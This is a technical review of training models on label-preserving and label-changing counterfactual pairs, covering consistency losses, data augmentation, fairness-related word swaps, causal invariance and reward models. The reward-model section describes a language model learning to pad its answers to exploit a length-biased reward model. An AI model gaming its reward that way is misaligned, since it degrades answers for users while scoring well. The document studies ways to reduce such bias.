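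## How can both kinds of pair be trained together, and does it help?

A training loss can include a separate term for each kind of pair. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output on an original input, *x*⁺ a copy with the same correct answer, and *x*⁻ a copy with a different one. The general objective is

*L* = *L*(task) + α*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*⁺)) + β max(0, *m* − *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*⁻))),

where *d* measures how far apart two outputs are and *m* is a margin. The pairwise version of balanced adversarial training has this form, with *d* computed from the model's internal representations. As there, the α term pulls label-preserving pairs together and the β term pushes label-changing pairs apart.

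The task loss has to stay, because a model can satisfy the other two terms while giving wrong answers. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model for answering questions about medical images, when trained only to respond identically to paraphrased questions, answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding an ordinary loss on the correct answers fixed this. A classifier can likewise satisfy the β term by calling every negative review positive and every positive review negative, since this keeps the two versions of each review as far apart as possible.

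### Labelled copies or a penalty on the pair

A simpler approach leaves out both extra terms and adds the edited copies to the training set with their correct labels. If the model classifies every copy correctly with full confidence, its outputs already agree on label-preserving pairs and differ on label-changing ones, so the extra terms add nothing. The two approaches give different results when the fit is imperfect or the labels are noisy. In Garg and colleagues' work on toxic comments, for example, a penalty nearly closed a gap that training on swapped copies had barely narrowed.

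Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, worked out the difference for label-preserving pairs in linear regression. Suppose there are *N* examples with *p* features each, the labels contain noise with variance σ², and the edits change *k* irrelevant features. The expected error, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is

- (*p* − *k*)σ²/*N* with a penalty strong enough to force equal outputs, and
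- (*p* − *k* + *k*′)σ²/*N* with labelled copies, where *k*′ lies between 0 and *k*.

With 50 examples, 30 features, a noise variance of 1 and edits that change 25 features, the penalty gives an error of 0.1, while labelled copies give errors from 0.1 to 0.6, depending on the edit.

The penalty forces the weight on every edited feature to zero, so the model has only *p* − *k* weights left to learn. Labelled copies have the same effect only if they cancel the chance correlations between the irrelevant features and the labels. An edit that reverses a feature's sign does this, because any correlation in the originals appears with the opposite sign in the copies. An edit that doubles the feature repeats the correlation, so the model keeps some weight on that feature.

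Yang and colleagues also compared the approaches on 10,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy was 62.8% without altered copies and 69.4% with seven labelled copies of each photograph. With a penalty in place of the copies' labels, accuracy was 68.6% at a weight of 1, 70.6% at 5, 70.5% at 10 and 68.7% at 20. The penalty's advantage was larger with fewer copies, at 2.1 points with one copy per photograph and 1.0 with fifteen.

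The result reversed when each copy went through ten random transformations in a row, with the penalty giving 69.0% and labelled copies 69.7%. The researchers think some of these copies no longer fitted their original label. According to their theory, a penalty with a well-chosen weight should tolerate such heavy edits better than labelled copies, but they kept the weight at 10 in this comparison.

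How to train on label-changing pairs depends mainly on whether the new correct label is known. If an edit turns a damning review into praise, the new label is "positive", and it is enough to add the edited review to the training data with that label. Sometimes, however, we know only that the old label is no longer correct.

### Separate losses for a dialogue system

Niu and Bansal had this problem with systems that answer technical questions, which they trained on the million support chats in the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. If an edit changes "install" to "uninstall", the original human reply is wrong, and nobody has written a new one.

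They used five kinds of should-not-change edit: swapping neighbouring words, dropping common words such as "the", replacing words with paraphrases, rephrasing whole sentences and adding grammatical errors. The original reply still fits after these edits, so they trained the system to make it likely, using the ordinary likelihood loss. For the should-change edits, which negated a verb or replaced a word with its opposite, they added a max-margin loss:

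max(0, *M* + log *P*(*r* | *x*⁻) − log *P*(*r* | *x*)).

Here *r* is a reply and *M* is a margin of 0.1. The loss is positive until the reply is sufficiently more likely after the original question than after the edited one. A system that had finished its ordinary training would meet this condition too easily if *r* were the human reply, so Niu and Bansal used the reply that the system itself currently gave to the original question.

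The next table shows results for VHRED, one of the two systems. Each cell gives two F1 scores, one for technical verbs and one for technical nouns, which measure how well those words in the system's replies match those in the human replies. Before the extra training, the scores on unedited questions were 5.94 and 3.52.

| Edit used in training | Edited questions, before | Edited questions, after | Unedited questions, after |
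|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 6.10 / 3.42 | 6.47 / 3.64 | 6.42 / 3.74 |
| Dropped words | 5.49 / 3.44 | 6.23 / 3.82 | 6.29 / 3.71 |
| Paraphrased words | 5.38 / 3.18 | 6.39 / 3.83 | 6.32 / 3.87 |
| Rephrased sentences | 4.25 / 2.48 | 5.89 / 3.60 | 6.11 / 3.66 |
| Grammatical errors | 5.60 / 3.09 | 5.93 / 3.67 | 6.05 / 3.69 |
| All five of the above | not reported | not reported | 6.74 / 3.97 |
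| Negation | 6.06 / 3.42 | 5.01 / 3.12 | 6.07 / 3.46 |
| Opposites | 5.85 / 3.56 | 5.43 / 3.43 | 5.98 / 3.56 |

In the last two rows, a lower score on edited questions is better, because the scores still compare the system's replies with the old human replies. Before the extra training, neither negation nor opposites changed the scores significantly, which is a sign of under-sensitivity. Afterwards, scores on edited questions fell, while scores on unedited questions stayed about the same.

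The combined run gave the best result. The abstract describes it as training on "all strategies combined", but the table and main text list only the five should-not-change edits. The experiment therefore shows that each kind of edit can work with a suitable loss, but it does not show what happens when one system trains on both kinds. The combined run also had five sets of edited questions, so its better result may come partly from having more data.

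For the other system, training on negation also improved the scores on unedited questions, from 5.67 and 3.73 to 6.10 and 3.93. Niu and Bansal repeated the training with random questions in place of the edited ones and found no significant change. That control included the same ordinary training on unedited questions, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

Their other three should-change edits were for a task in which two bots chat to find the one entry that their private lists share. Replacing every word except entity names with random words left the success rate about the same (95%, compared with 94% normally), so the bots evidently didn't use those other words. Replacing the names with misleading ones reduced the rate to 77%.

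Niu and Bansal used these three edits only for testing. An edit that exposes a fault in testing can be useless or harmful in training. For example, a reply is already very unlikely after random words, so training on them with the max-margin loss would hardly change the system. Training on misleading names would teach a bot to ignore names it ought to use.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *To Answer or Not to Answer?*, trained on both kinds at once. Their contrastive loss compares a question that a passage answers with two near-copies, one that the passage also answers and one that it doesn't. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset with unanswerable questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 0.86 to 2.14 percentage points. This gain is from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much each kind of copy contributed.

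### Each kind alone, and both together

In *FlipDA*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of copy using only 32 training examples per task. They first wrote one copy of each kind by hand for every example, then trained on the originals plus one kind. The label-changing copies raised accuracy from 81.6% to 91.1% on CB and from 68.1% to 76.1% on RTE, two inference datasets. On WSC, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, they raised it from 79.5% to 85.6%. They made little or no difference on two other tasks. The label-preserving copies never changed accuracy by more than about a point. This experiment had equal numbers of the two kinds of copy, but no run combined them.

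FlipDA itself writes the copies automatically. A language model called T5 fills in blanks in an example to suit a chosen label, which may be the old one or a new one. A classifier trained on the 32 originals then picks the candidate that it considers most probable for each label. These are the results for DeBERTa, a language model with over a billion parameters, in per cent:

| Task | No copies | Label-preserving only | Label-changing only | Both |
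|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| CB (inference, three labels) | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 87.7 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| RTE (inference, two labels) | 82.0 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
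| Average | 74.7 | 74.3 | 76.7 | 78.6 |

Training on both kinds of copies together gave the best result on every task, and label-changing copies alone came second on most. Label-preserving copies alone gave a slightly worse average than no copies at all. (The average also includes a second measure for CB and MultiRC.) With a smaller model, ALBERT, label-preserving copies alone gave 68.3%, slightly better than the 67.7% with no copies. Label-changing copies alone gave 69.0%, and both kinds together gave 71.9%.

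The runs in this comparison used different amounts of data. FlipDA adds at most one copy per label for each original, so on a task with two labels the combined run could have twice as many copies as either of the others. But the extra text can't easily explain the whole gain. With DeBERTa, label-preserving copies lowered the average by 0.4 points on their own and raised it by 1.9 when added to label-changing ones. For both models, the gain from using both kinds together was more than twice the sum of their separate gains. A run with two label-changing copies per example would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra data.

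Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues kept the number of copies fixed. They made copies of RTE examples with a program that randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words, and kept the original labels. With these copies, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 77.4%. The researchers then looked for copies whose correct label had changed. Replacing these with the originals brought accuracy back to 80.8%. Giving them their correct new labels instead, so that the set contained both kinds of edit, raised it to 83.4%. Relabelling only brought ALBERT's accuracy back to about where it had started (61.1%, compared with 61.4% without copies). The researchers note that their relabelling was partly subjective.

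All these tests used ordinary examples. They show that both kinds of copy can help a model learn from very little data, but they don't measure over-sensitivity or under-sensitivity.

### Groups of edits with mixed answers

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, obtained both kinds of pair from one round of editing. They asked crowd workers to make small changes to BoolQ questions that would flip the answer. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers kept the majority's answer whether or not it had flipped. This produced about 17,000 questions in roughly 4,000 groups, each based on one original question. Two edits that both flip the answer have the same answer as each other, so even a group of successful flips contains both kinds of pair.

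With the training set fixed at 3,700 questions, accuracy on two of three test sets was no different whether the questions were separate or came in groups of up to four. An edited question therefore helped about as much as a new one. With the number of groups fixed at 1,000, accuracy rose as each group grew from one question to four, but so did the total number of questions.

The case for editing is therefore mainly its cost. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs *r*, then *C* groups of *c* questions cost

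*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)*C*.

Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 per edited question, compared with perhaps $0.60 for writing one from scratch, so *r* is about 1/3. The budget for 1,500 separate questions would then buy 750 groups of four, or 3,000 questions. The researchers estimate that the groups would improve results by about 10% on expert-edited questions and 5% on questions from another dataset.

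With the full datasets, the edited questions worked best when added to ordinary ones. Training RoBERTa on both gave 76.4% on the expert-edited questions and 85.5% on ordinary BoolQ questions, compared with 71.1% and 86.1% for training on ordinary questions alone. Training on the edited collection alone gave 69.3% and 78.6%, perhaps because its 9,727 training questions came from just 2,408 originals. Khashabi and colleagues didn't train separately on edits that flipped the answer and edits that didn't, so the contribution of each is unknown.

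### Using both kinds to choose what to learn

*CROP* (Li, He and Du, 2026) uses edited pairs to decide which parts of an answer a model should learn from. It is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes an answer and a stronger "teacher" model gives its own probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. On-policy distillation normally counts every token equally, including routine phrases that would fit any problem.

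CROP needs two edited versions of each maths problem, a paraphrase and a version with one changed condition. In one problem, a cook inherits $500 and the student has to find the value of the whole estate. Raising the cook's inheritance to $600 changes the answer from $7,000 to $8,400. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the versions and checked them in a separate pass, which left 16,594 usable problems.

The student answers only the original problem. The teacher then processes that same answer three times, once after each version of the problem. Let *P*ₒ, *P*ₚ and *P*ᶜ be its probabilities for the token at position *t* after the original, the paraphrase and the changed version. The score is

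*s*ₜ = JSD(*P*ₒ, *P*ᶜ) − JSD(*P*ₒ, *P*ₚ),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A high score means that the teacher's probabilities depend more on the changed condition than on the wording. The student trains on the top-scoring 20% of tokens in each answer. It never trains on the edited problems, so its loss contains no α or β term.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of competition maths problems. These are the average scores, in per cent, for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, which started at 21.15:

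| Tokens used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 23.99 |
| Random 20% | 24.42 |
| 20% with the largest reaction to the changed condition | 24.46 |
| 20% with the smallest reaction to the paraphrase | 23.69 |
| 20% with the lowest CROP scores | 24.92 |
| 20% with the highest CROP scores | 26.98 |

The best competing method scored 25.55. With a 4-billion-parameter student, CROP scored 52.22, compared with 51.26 for the best competitor and 48.94 for training on all tokens.

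Neither reaction alone was much use for choosing tokens, which suggests that comparing them matters. But the reversed ranking, which picks the tokens that CROP rates lowest, also did better than random choice and either reaction alone. If the score ranked tokens by their value for training, the reversed ranking should have done worst. Differences of half a point may therefore be noise, and Li and colleagues didn't repeat the training with other random seeds. One of the four tests has only 30 problems with eight attempts each, so CROP's 2.5-point lead over the reversed ranking on that test is a difference of six correct answers.

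The selection methods all used the same problems and the same share of tokens, so CROP's lead over them can't come from a larger training set. CROP requires extra computation, because the teacher has to process each answer again for the edited versions. The experiments cover only maths and two pairs of models from the Qwen family.

Li and colleagues also note that a low score may mean either that the token rightly stays the same or that the teacher has failed to react to a condition that matters. A high score may include an overreaction to some leftover difference between the versions. The score therefore depends on the teacher not having either fault to a serious degree, and it doesn't measure whether a token is correct.

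### How many of each?

None of these experiments varied the ratio of the two kinds of pair while keeping the total fixed. With labelled copies, an equal split can create a new shortcut.

In the earlier example, genre matched the verdict in 900 of 1,000 film reviews, and in 1,000 of 2,000 once each review had a copy with the verdict flipped. Suppose each review also gets a third version, with the original verdict and the opposite genre. Genre matches the verdict in only 100 of these, so the total becomes 1,100 of 3,000, or 37%. A model could then gain a little accuracy by predicting the verdict that doesn't match the genre.

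Choosing the genre at random in the third version would bring the figure back to 50%, as would adding a fourth version with both the verdict and the genre reversed. The right number of copies therefore depends on what the label-preserving edits do to the spurious feature. A penalty on differences between the two versions avoids this problem because it encourages the model to ignore genre whatever the totals are.

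The balance of labels also matters. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, DeBERTa reached 82.0% accuracy on RTE without any copies. Accuracy fell to 80.9% with only copies that changed "entailment" to "not entailment", and to 76.9% with only copies edited in the other direction. Label-changing copies in both directions raised it to 83.5%. A poor result from one kind of pair may therefore reflect unbalanced labels.

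Chen, Ji and Evans came closest to testing the ratio when they varied the weights α and β on the same data and measured both kinds of error. Putting more weight on one kind of pair left the model more vulnerable to the error that the other kind is meant to prevent. The experiment covered one model on one task, but if the trade-off is general, the best ratio will depend on which error does more harm in use.

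## Who decides which changes should matter, and how are the pairs checked?

Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" in a product review reverses its sentiment, so the edit is label-changing for a sentiment classifier. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) use the same edit as a label-preserving one, because they want a model that predicts whether shoppers will vote the review helpful to give the same prediction for both versions. Similarly, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* that two biographies that differ only in signs of gender may count as alike in a professional context, but not in online dating.

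The two texts alone don't determine which kind of pair they form. That depends on what the model is for, which someone has to decide. Treating a label-changing pair as label-preserving teaches the model to ignore a change that matters, and the opposite mistake teaches it to react to a change that doesn't.

### Edits by people

Kaushik and colleagues rejected very few of the film-review edits. For the inference examples, they asked three other workers to check each label and resolved any disagreements themselves. They discarded about 9% of this data, but that figure overstates the error rate because they kept an example only if it had valid edits of both the premise and the hypothesis for both new labels.

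The workers agreed much less about *what* to change. Two of them edited each review, and on average both had changed only 25.5% of the places that either had changed. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. There are many ways to turn a bad review into a good one, so low overlap isn't an error. Varied edits may even help, because a model can learn to ignore relevant features that no editor changes.

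Gardner and colleagues preferred experts because the finer points of a dataset are hard to explain to crowd workers. The time per edit varied a lot by task. An edit for sentence parsing took them about fifteen minutes, several times as long as most others. They thought programs could handle paraphrases and simple word swaps, but not most label-changing edits, since a program that can reliably change an example's correct label must already be able to do the task.

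### Synonyms, antonyms and looser wording

Swapping words from a list takes much less work, but many "synonyms" change the meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied four programs that search for word swaps that fool a classifier. They showed crowd workers single swaps with a few words of context and asked whether they agreed that the meaning had stayed the same. The average rating was above "somewhat agree" for 24% of the best program's swaps and 3% of the worst program's.

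Most attacks swap several words, and one bad swap can make the whole text unacceptable. If each swap is acceptable with probability *q*, independently of the others, a text with *k* swaps is acceptable with probability *q*ᵏ. If *q* is 24%, that probability is under 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues estimate that only 1–4% of the successful attacks preserved the meaning throughout.

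*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a much lower error rate. Annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap, and it stayed the same for 85% of ordinary examples and 71% of examples chosen because a model was vulnerable near them. The two studies' results probably differ partly because they asked annotators different questions. A clumsy synonym can change what a sentence means without changing whether the reviewer liked the film, and a label-preserving pair only needs the sentiment to stay the same. Even so, an error rate of 15–29% is high when the loss will force the model to give both texts in a pair the same output.

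*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking the people who check an edit whether it preserves the meaning, not whether the two texts are similar, because texts that differ by only a few words can look similar even when their meanings differ.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied a stricter test to texts edited by 14 attack methods, which included adding typos, substituting synonyms and paraphrasing. They kept an edited text only if at least four of five annotators gave it the original label, and about 10% passed. These methods searched for texts that fool models, which probably favours texts that also confuse people, so ordinary edits should pass more often.

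Paraphrases can also lose a detail that the answer depends on. In one inference example from Kaushik and colleagues, the premise mentions a lady with a baby and four other children. "The lady has three children" counts as a contradiction, but "The lady has many children" counts as an entailment. Replacing "three" with "many" would not change the sentiment of most film reviews.

Antonyms can have the opposite fault and leave the label unchanged, as in the earlier example about the weather. Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*, give the example of an "interesting and important film". Replacing only "interesting" gives a "boring and important film", which is muddled, but a program would still label it negative. Their method therefore replaces up to three words together and looks for the group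 that shifts a classifier's prediction most. This makes half-finished edits less likely, but a shift in the prediction doesn't prove that the correct label has changed.

### Edits by language models

Language models write more fluent edits, but those edits often fail to flip the label. *iFlip* (2026), the paper on repeated edits described earlier, reports that competing methods commonly change only some of the references to a person or thing, or make edits that don't fit the context.

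*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured the failures by having 90 native English speakers label edits written by five language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using two prompting methods. The correct answer had changed in 42–73% of the sentiment edits, 62–87% of the news-topic edits and all the inference edits. Each figure comes from 45 texts, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. The perfect score on inference is also less impressive than it looks because there are three labels, so an edit meant to produce a contradiction would count as a flip even if it produced a neutral pair.

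The researchers then tried language models as judges. Even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human one by 22.78 points on average. The judges mostly counted too many flips for sentiment and too few for inference. In one set of sentiment edits by Llama3-70B, people counted 42% as flipped, while Llama3-70B itself counted about 86%. Models fine-tuned on the task were the most accurate on ordinary examples but judged edits poorly. The most reliable judges were not fine-tuned on the dataset and came from a different model family than the model that wrote the edits.

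In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to fill in blanks to suit a new label, with a penalty for restoring the original words. This raised the flip rate on inference examples from 23.65% to 68.56%. They then used a classifier trained on the original data to check the edits, and kept only those it gave the intended label. That classifier may have learned the shortcuts that the pairs are supposed to remove, so it can accept an edit for the wrong reason. Even so, training with the edits raised BERT's average accuracy on six tests outside the training data from 60.4% to 68.4%, although some of that gain may come from the extra data.

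(Reward models allow another approach, neutral pairs built from unrelated questions, which the next section covers.)

### Predicting whether an edit flipped the label

Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, have people label a small share of the edits and use a second classifier to label the rest. This pairwise classifier receives the original text, its label and the edited text, and predicts the edited text's label. In the fuller version, it also receives the main classifier's predictions for both texts.

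The pairwise classifier has an easier task because it sees both texts. For example, an edit might turn "this movie was amazing" into "this movie was supposed to be amazing". A sentiment classifier that relies on "amazing" will label both versions positive. The pairwise classifier can learn from a few labelled pairs that inserting "supposed to be" tends to flip the label, and apply this to other reviews.

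The researchers tested the method on short sentences from film reviews. A program called Polyjuice made eight kinds of edit, such as negations, insertions and changed quantities. People labelled 100 edited sentences to train the pairwise classifier, which then labelled another 900. The researchers then trained the main classifier, RoBERTa, on all 1,000. The method also steers Polyjuice towards edits whose labels are uncertain.

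The next table gives error rates in per cent. The first column of results shows the average over the eight kinds of edit, measured on edited sentences held back from training. The other columns show results on ordinary reviews and tweets from other sources.

| Source of the labels for the other 900 edits | Held-back edits | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edited sentences at all | 19.2 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
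| None: only the 100 with human labels | 5.0 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Original label, reversed for negations | 7.3 | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| Main classifier's own prediction | 6.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Pairwise classifier, full method | 1.9 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

The 100 human labels account for most of the improvement on held-back edits. Adding 900 more edits and assuming their labels had not changed made the results worse than using the 100 alone, and it raised the error rate on all four outside sources. Adding 900 edits labeled by the pairwise classifier helped. Part of the gain on outside sources came from steering the edits. Without steering, the error rate on Amazon reviews was 17.2%.

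Once people had labeled 100 of the 1,000 edits, labeling more improved the results little, even when they labeled all 1,000. At the 15 cents per check that Kaushik and colleagues paid, labeling the other 900 would cost only $135, so the saving matters mainly for much larger sets.

The pairwise classifier also worked on kinds of edit it had not been trained on. When the researchers left one kind of edit out of the pairwise classifier's training, the main classifier's error rate on that kind stayed between 1.5% and 2.5%. When they left it out of the main classifier's training as well, the error rate rose to between 5% and 13%. They did not study edits on which human raters disagree. Both of their tasks (the other was spotting duplicate questions) have only two labels, so knowing that a label has changed is enough to determine the new one, whereas with three labels there would be two possibilities.

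### When swapping a group name changes the answer

Garg and colleagues used a penalty called counterfactual logit pairing on toxic-comment detectors. It compares raw scores, called logits, and assumes that swapping one group name for another doesn't change the correct label.

Garg and colleagues call the exceptions asymmetric counterfactuals. Their examples include "That's so gay" and "black power", which becomes "white power" when someone swaps the colour. Song and colleagues give the example "They are good at making money", which is harmless until replacing "They" with "Jews" turns it into a stereotype. If a detector has to score both versions alike, it must either flag the harmless one or let the stereotype through, so a rule meant to protect a group can expose it to more abuse.

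Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. They reasoned that a harmless comment usually stays harmless when it mentions a different group, whereas a comment that is toxic only because it attacks a particular group stops being toxic after most swaps.

Even when the penalty applied only to non-toxic comments, the detector lost most of its ability to tell toxic comments from their swapped versions. With ordinary training, the average difference in predicted toxicity between a toxic comment and its swapped versions was 0.241. It fell to 0.010 with the penalty on all comments (at λ = 1) and to 0.029 with the penalty on non-toxic comments only.

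The word vectors may explain why. The average similarity between the vectors for group names, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, was 0.25 after ordinary training, 0.87 with a stronger penalty on all comments, and 0.81 with that penalty on non-toxic comments only. A detector that represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically in harmless comments has little left to distinguish them by in an insult. These were small networks from 2018. A modern language model represents a word differently in different contexts, so it might treat the two words alike in harmless comments and still distinguish them in insults.

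Dorner and colleagues let people decide which swaps should matter. They made candidate pairs with a longer word list, a program that rewrites mentions of groups, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Word lists alone produce some absurd pairs, such as "white house" and "black house". Crowd workers then judged whether the two versions of a comment deserved the same treatment from a toxicity detector, and approved more than 75% of the pairs. Because checking every pair would cost too much, the researchers trained a BERT-based classifier on the workers' answers. At each round, they asked workers about the pairs for which its predictions were least certain. They then used the classifier to select pairs for counterfactual logit pairing.

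### Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

Sometimes nobody can make reliable pairs. For example, it is hard to automate changing the sentiment of a long review without changing anything else. Veitch and colleagues show how to train for invariance on ordinary data instead, as long as each example records the property that should not matter, *Z*. For a text *X* with label *Y*, the model's prediction *f*(*X*) should stay the same if *Z* alone were different. This implies a statistical pattern in ordinary data that a penalty can enforce, but the right pattern depends on how the labels came about.

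Sometimes the label causes the text, as when a reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. Here *Y* is the rating and *Z* might be the film's genre. The prediction *f*(*X*) should then be independent of *Z* given *Y*, meaning that predictions should not differ by genre among reviews with the same rating.

**The text causes the label.** Shoppers read a review and then vote on whether it is helpful. *Y* is the vote, and *Z* might be the review's sentiment. If a common cause, such as the type of product, links sentiment and votes, the condition is that *f*(*X*) is independent of *Z* overall, so positive and negative reviews should get the same distribution of predictions.

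Imposing the wrong condition can make a classifier less accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 comedies have good reviews, but only 20 of 100 horror films do. A perfect classifier that ignores genre predicts "good" for 80% of the comedies and 20% of the horror films. It meets the first condition but not the second, which requires it to predict "good" equally often for both genres. To do that, it would have to get at least 60 of the 200 reviews wrong.

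For helpfulness, the opposite mistake is to base the penalty on the first condition. Suppose we have 100 positive reviews, all of books, and 100 negative ones, all of shoes, and half of each group are detailed. Shoe buyers vote all the detailed reviews helpful and no others, while book buyers vote for all the detailed reviews and half of the rest. A classifier that predicts "helpful" only for detailed reviews does so for 50% of each group, as the second condition requires. Among the reviews that people voted helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 67% of the positive ones and 100% of the negative ones. A penalty based on the first condition would therefore penalize this classifier, even though it ignores sentiment.

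(There is an exception. If the link between *Y* and *Z* arises only from which examples got into the dataset, the first condition can also be right when the text causes the label.)

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT with Amazon reviews. In one test, they marked the words "the" and "a" so that the marks correlated with the star rating, then switched the marks. Switching them changed 1.4% of predictions with the matching penalty and, at best, 2.8% with the other penalty, strong versions of which greatly reduced accuracy. In another test, the label was whether the product was clothing, which influences what people write, and *Z* was sentiment. The mismatched penalty made the model react more to swapped adjectives than it did with no penalty.

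Even the right condition doesn't guarantee invariance for every text, because it applies to groups of examples. When someone can make reliable pairs, they are more direct evidence.

### Pairs without an agreed answer

Some people will take the sentence about Jews and money as a compliment and others as a slur. Developers can handle such pairs in three ways.

Developers can decide which changes should matter by writing a policy or taking a vote. This gives the model a consistent target, and others can inspect a written policy and object to it. The result of a vote doesn't show how divided people were. If 55% of people favour one answer, a majority of three randomly chosen people will pick it only about 57% of the time, so the label is close to a coin toss, yet it looks the same in the training data as a unanimous one.

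Pairs with disputed labels can be left out. Garg and colleagues recommend this for asymmetric counterfactuals, and *Adversarial GLUE* dropped every text without a clear majority for the original label. Leaving these pairs out avoids training on a label that many people would reject. But the failed attempt to spare toxic comments shows that training on the remaining pairs can still change a model's behaviour on the excluded ones.

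Developers can also accept either answer, so that the model makes no error whether or not its decision changes. A later section describes a scheme for language models that sorts cases into invariant, dependent and agnostic. For a classifier, developers could allow a larger difference between the two outputs before applying a penalty. Accepting either answer suits tasks with several reasonable responses better than content moderation, where a post either stays up or comes down and someone bears the consequences. It also gives developers an easy excuse for inconsistent behaviour if they decide which cases are contestable.

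None of these studies compared the three policies on the same pairs. Whichever policy developers choose for training, Garg and colleagues' result is a good reason to keep the disputed pairs in the *tests* and report them separately. Otherwise, nobody would notice if the model's treatment of them changed.

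## Does a reward model need both kinds of pair?

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that language model or to pick the best of several answers. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores just for being longer, the language model will learn to pad its answers. In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on label-changing pairs, with and without label-preserving pairs. Training on the label-changing pairs alone gave most of the improvement.

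### How a reward model comes to reward length

The training data consist of questions with two answers each, one of which somebody preferred. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores *r* of two answers into a probability that the first one wins:

*P*(*A*₁ beats *A*₂) = σ(*r*(*Q*, *A*₁) − *r*(*Q*, *A*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

If the first answer scores 2 points higher, it should win 88% of the time. Training minimises −log σ(*d*), where *d* is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. (A pairwise reward model takes both answers at once and outputs the probability directly.)

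The loss depends on which answer won, not on why. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer answer. In the paper's 700,000 comparisons, the winner was longer about 60% of the time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for one survey question. The better answer is a single question, and the worse one is a polite 14-item feedback form. A reward model that favors length, lists or courtesy would pick the form.

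Selection amplifies such a taste. When Liu and colleagues had an ordinary reward model choose the best of 64 answers, the chosen ones averaged 2,992 characters. With their improved reward model, the average was 1,770. (Reward models can also react to demographic words in a prompt, which a later section covers.)

### Answers borrowed from other questions

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM (robust reward model), makes new comparisons from existing answers without rewriting them. For each question, it takes the two original answers and adds four from two other questions chosen at random. An answer to the original question beats an answer to another question, and two answers to other questions tie. This gives eight new comparisons with a winner and six ties.

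An on-topic answer and an off-topic answer form a label-changing pair because they deserve different scores, although they differ by much more than a small edit. Two different off-topic answers form a label-preserving pair because they are equally useless.

The eight comparisons with a winner already remove much of the advantage of length, because an answer borrowed at random is as likely to be longer as shorter. If the winner is longer in 60% of the original comparisons and 50% of the new ones, it is longer in 51% overall, before we add any ties.

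This may explain why leaving out the ties made so little difference for Liu and colleagues. They used each reward model to train a language model, then compared its answers with GPT-4's, correcting for length. The win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 52.5% with RRM and 51.7% with RRM without ties. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, RRM without ties did best, scoring 8.44 against 8.31 for RRM and 7.27 for the ordinary reward model.

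RRM was trained on 2.4 million comparisons and the ordinary reward model on 700,000, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the method works. On RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

### Upgraded and degraded answers

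Crome, the method Srivastava and colleagues propose, adds label-changing pairs that each differ in only one respect. The paper's 2026 revision includes more experiments.

A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five attributes that matter for a question. When a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, it lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It then rewrites the losing answer to improve one attribute and the winning answer to damage one, with instructions to change nothing else. To damage accuracy, for example, it replaces the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with one that they make the sky brighter. Each rewritten answer forms a label-changing pair with its original. A language model then checks the edits and is meant to reject bad ones. In this example, it rejected the attempt to make the losing answer more concise.

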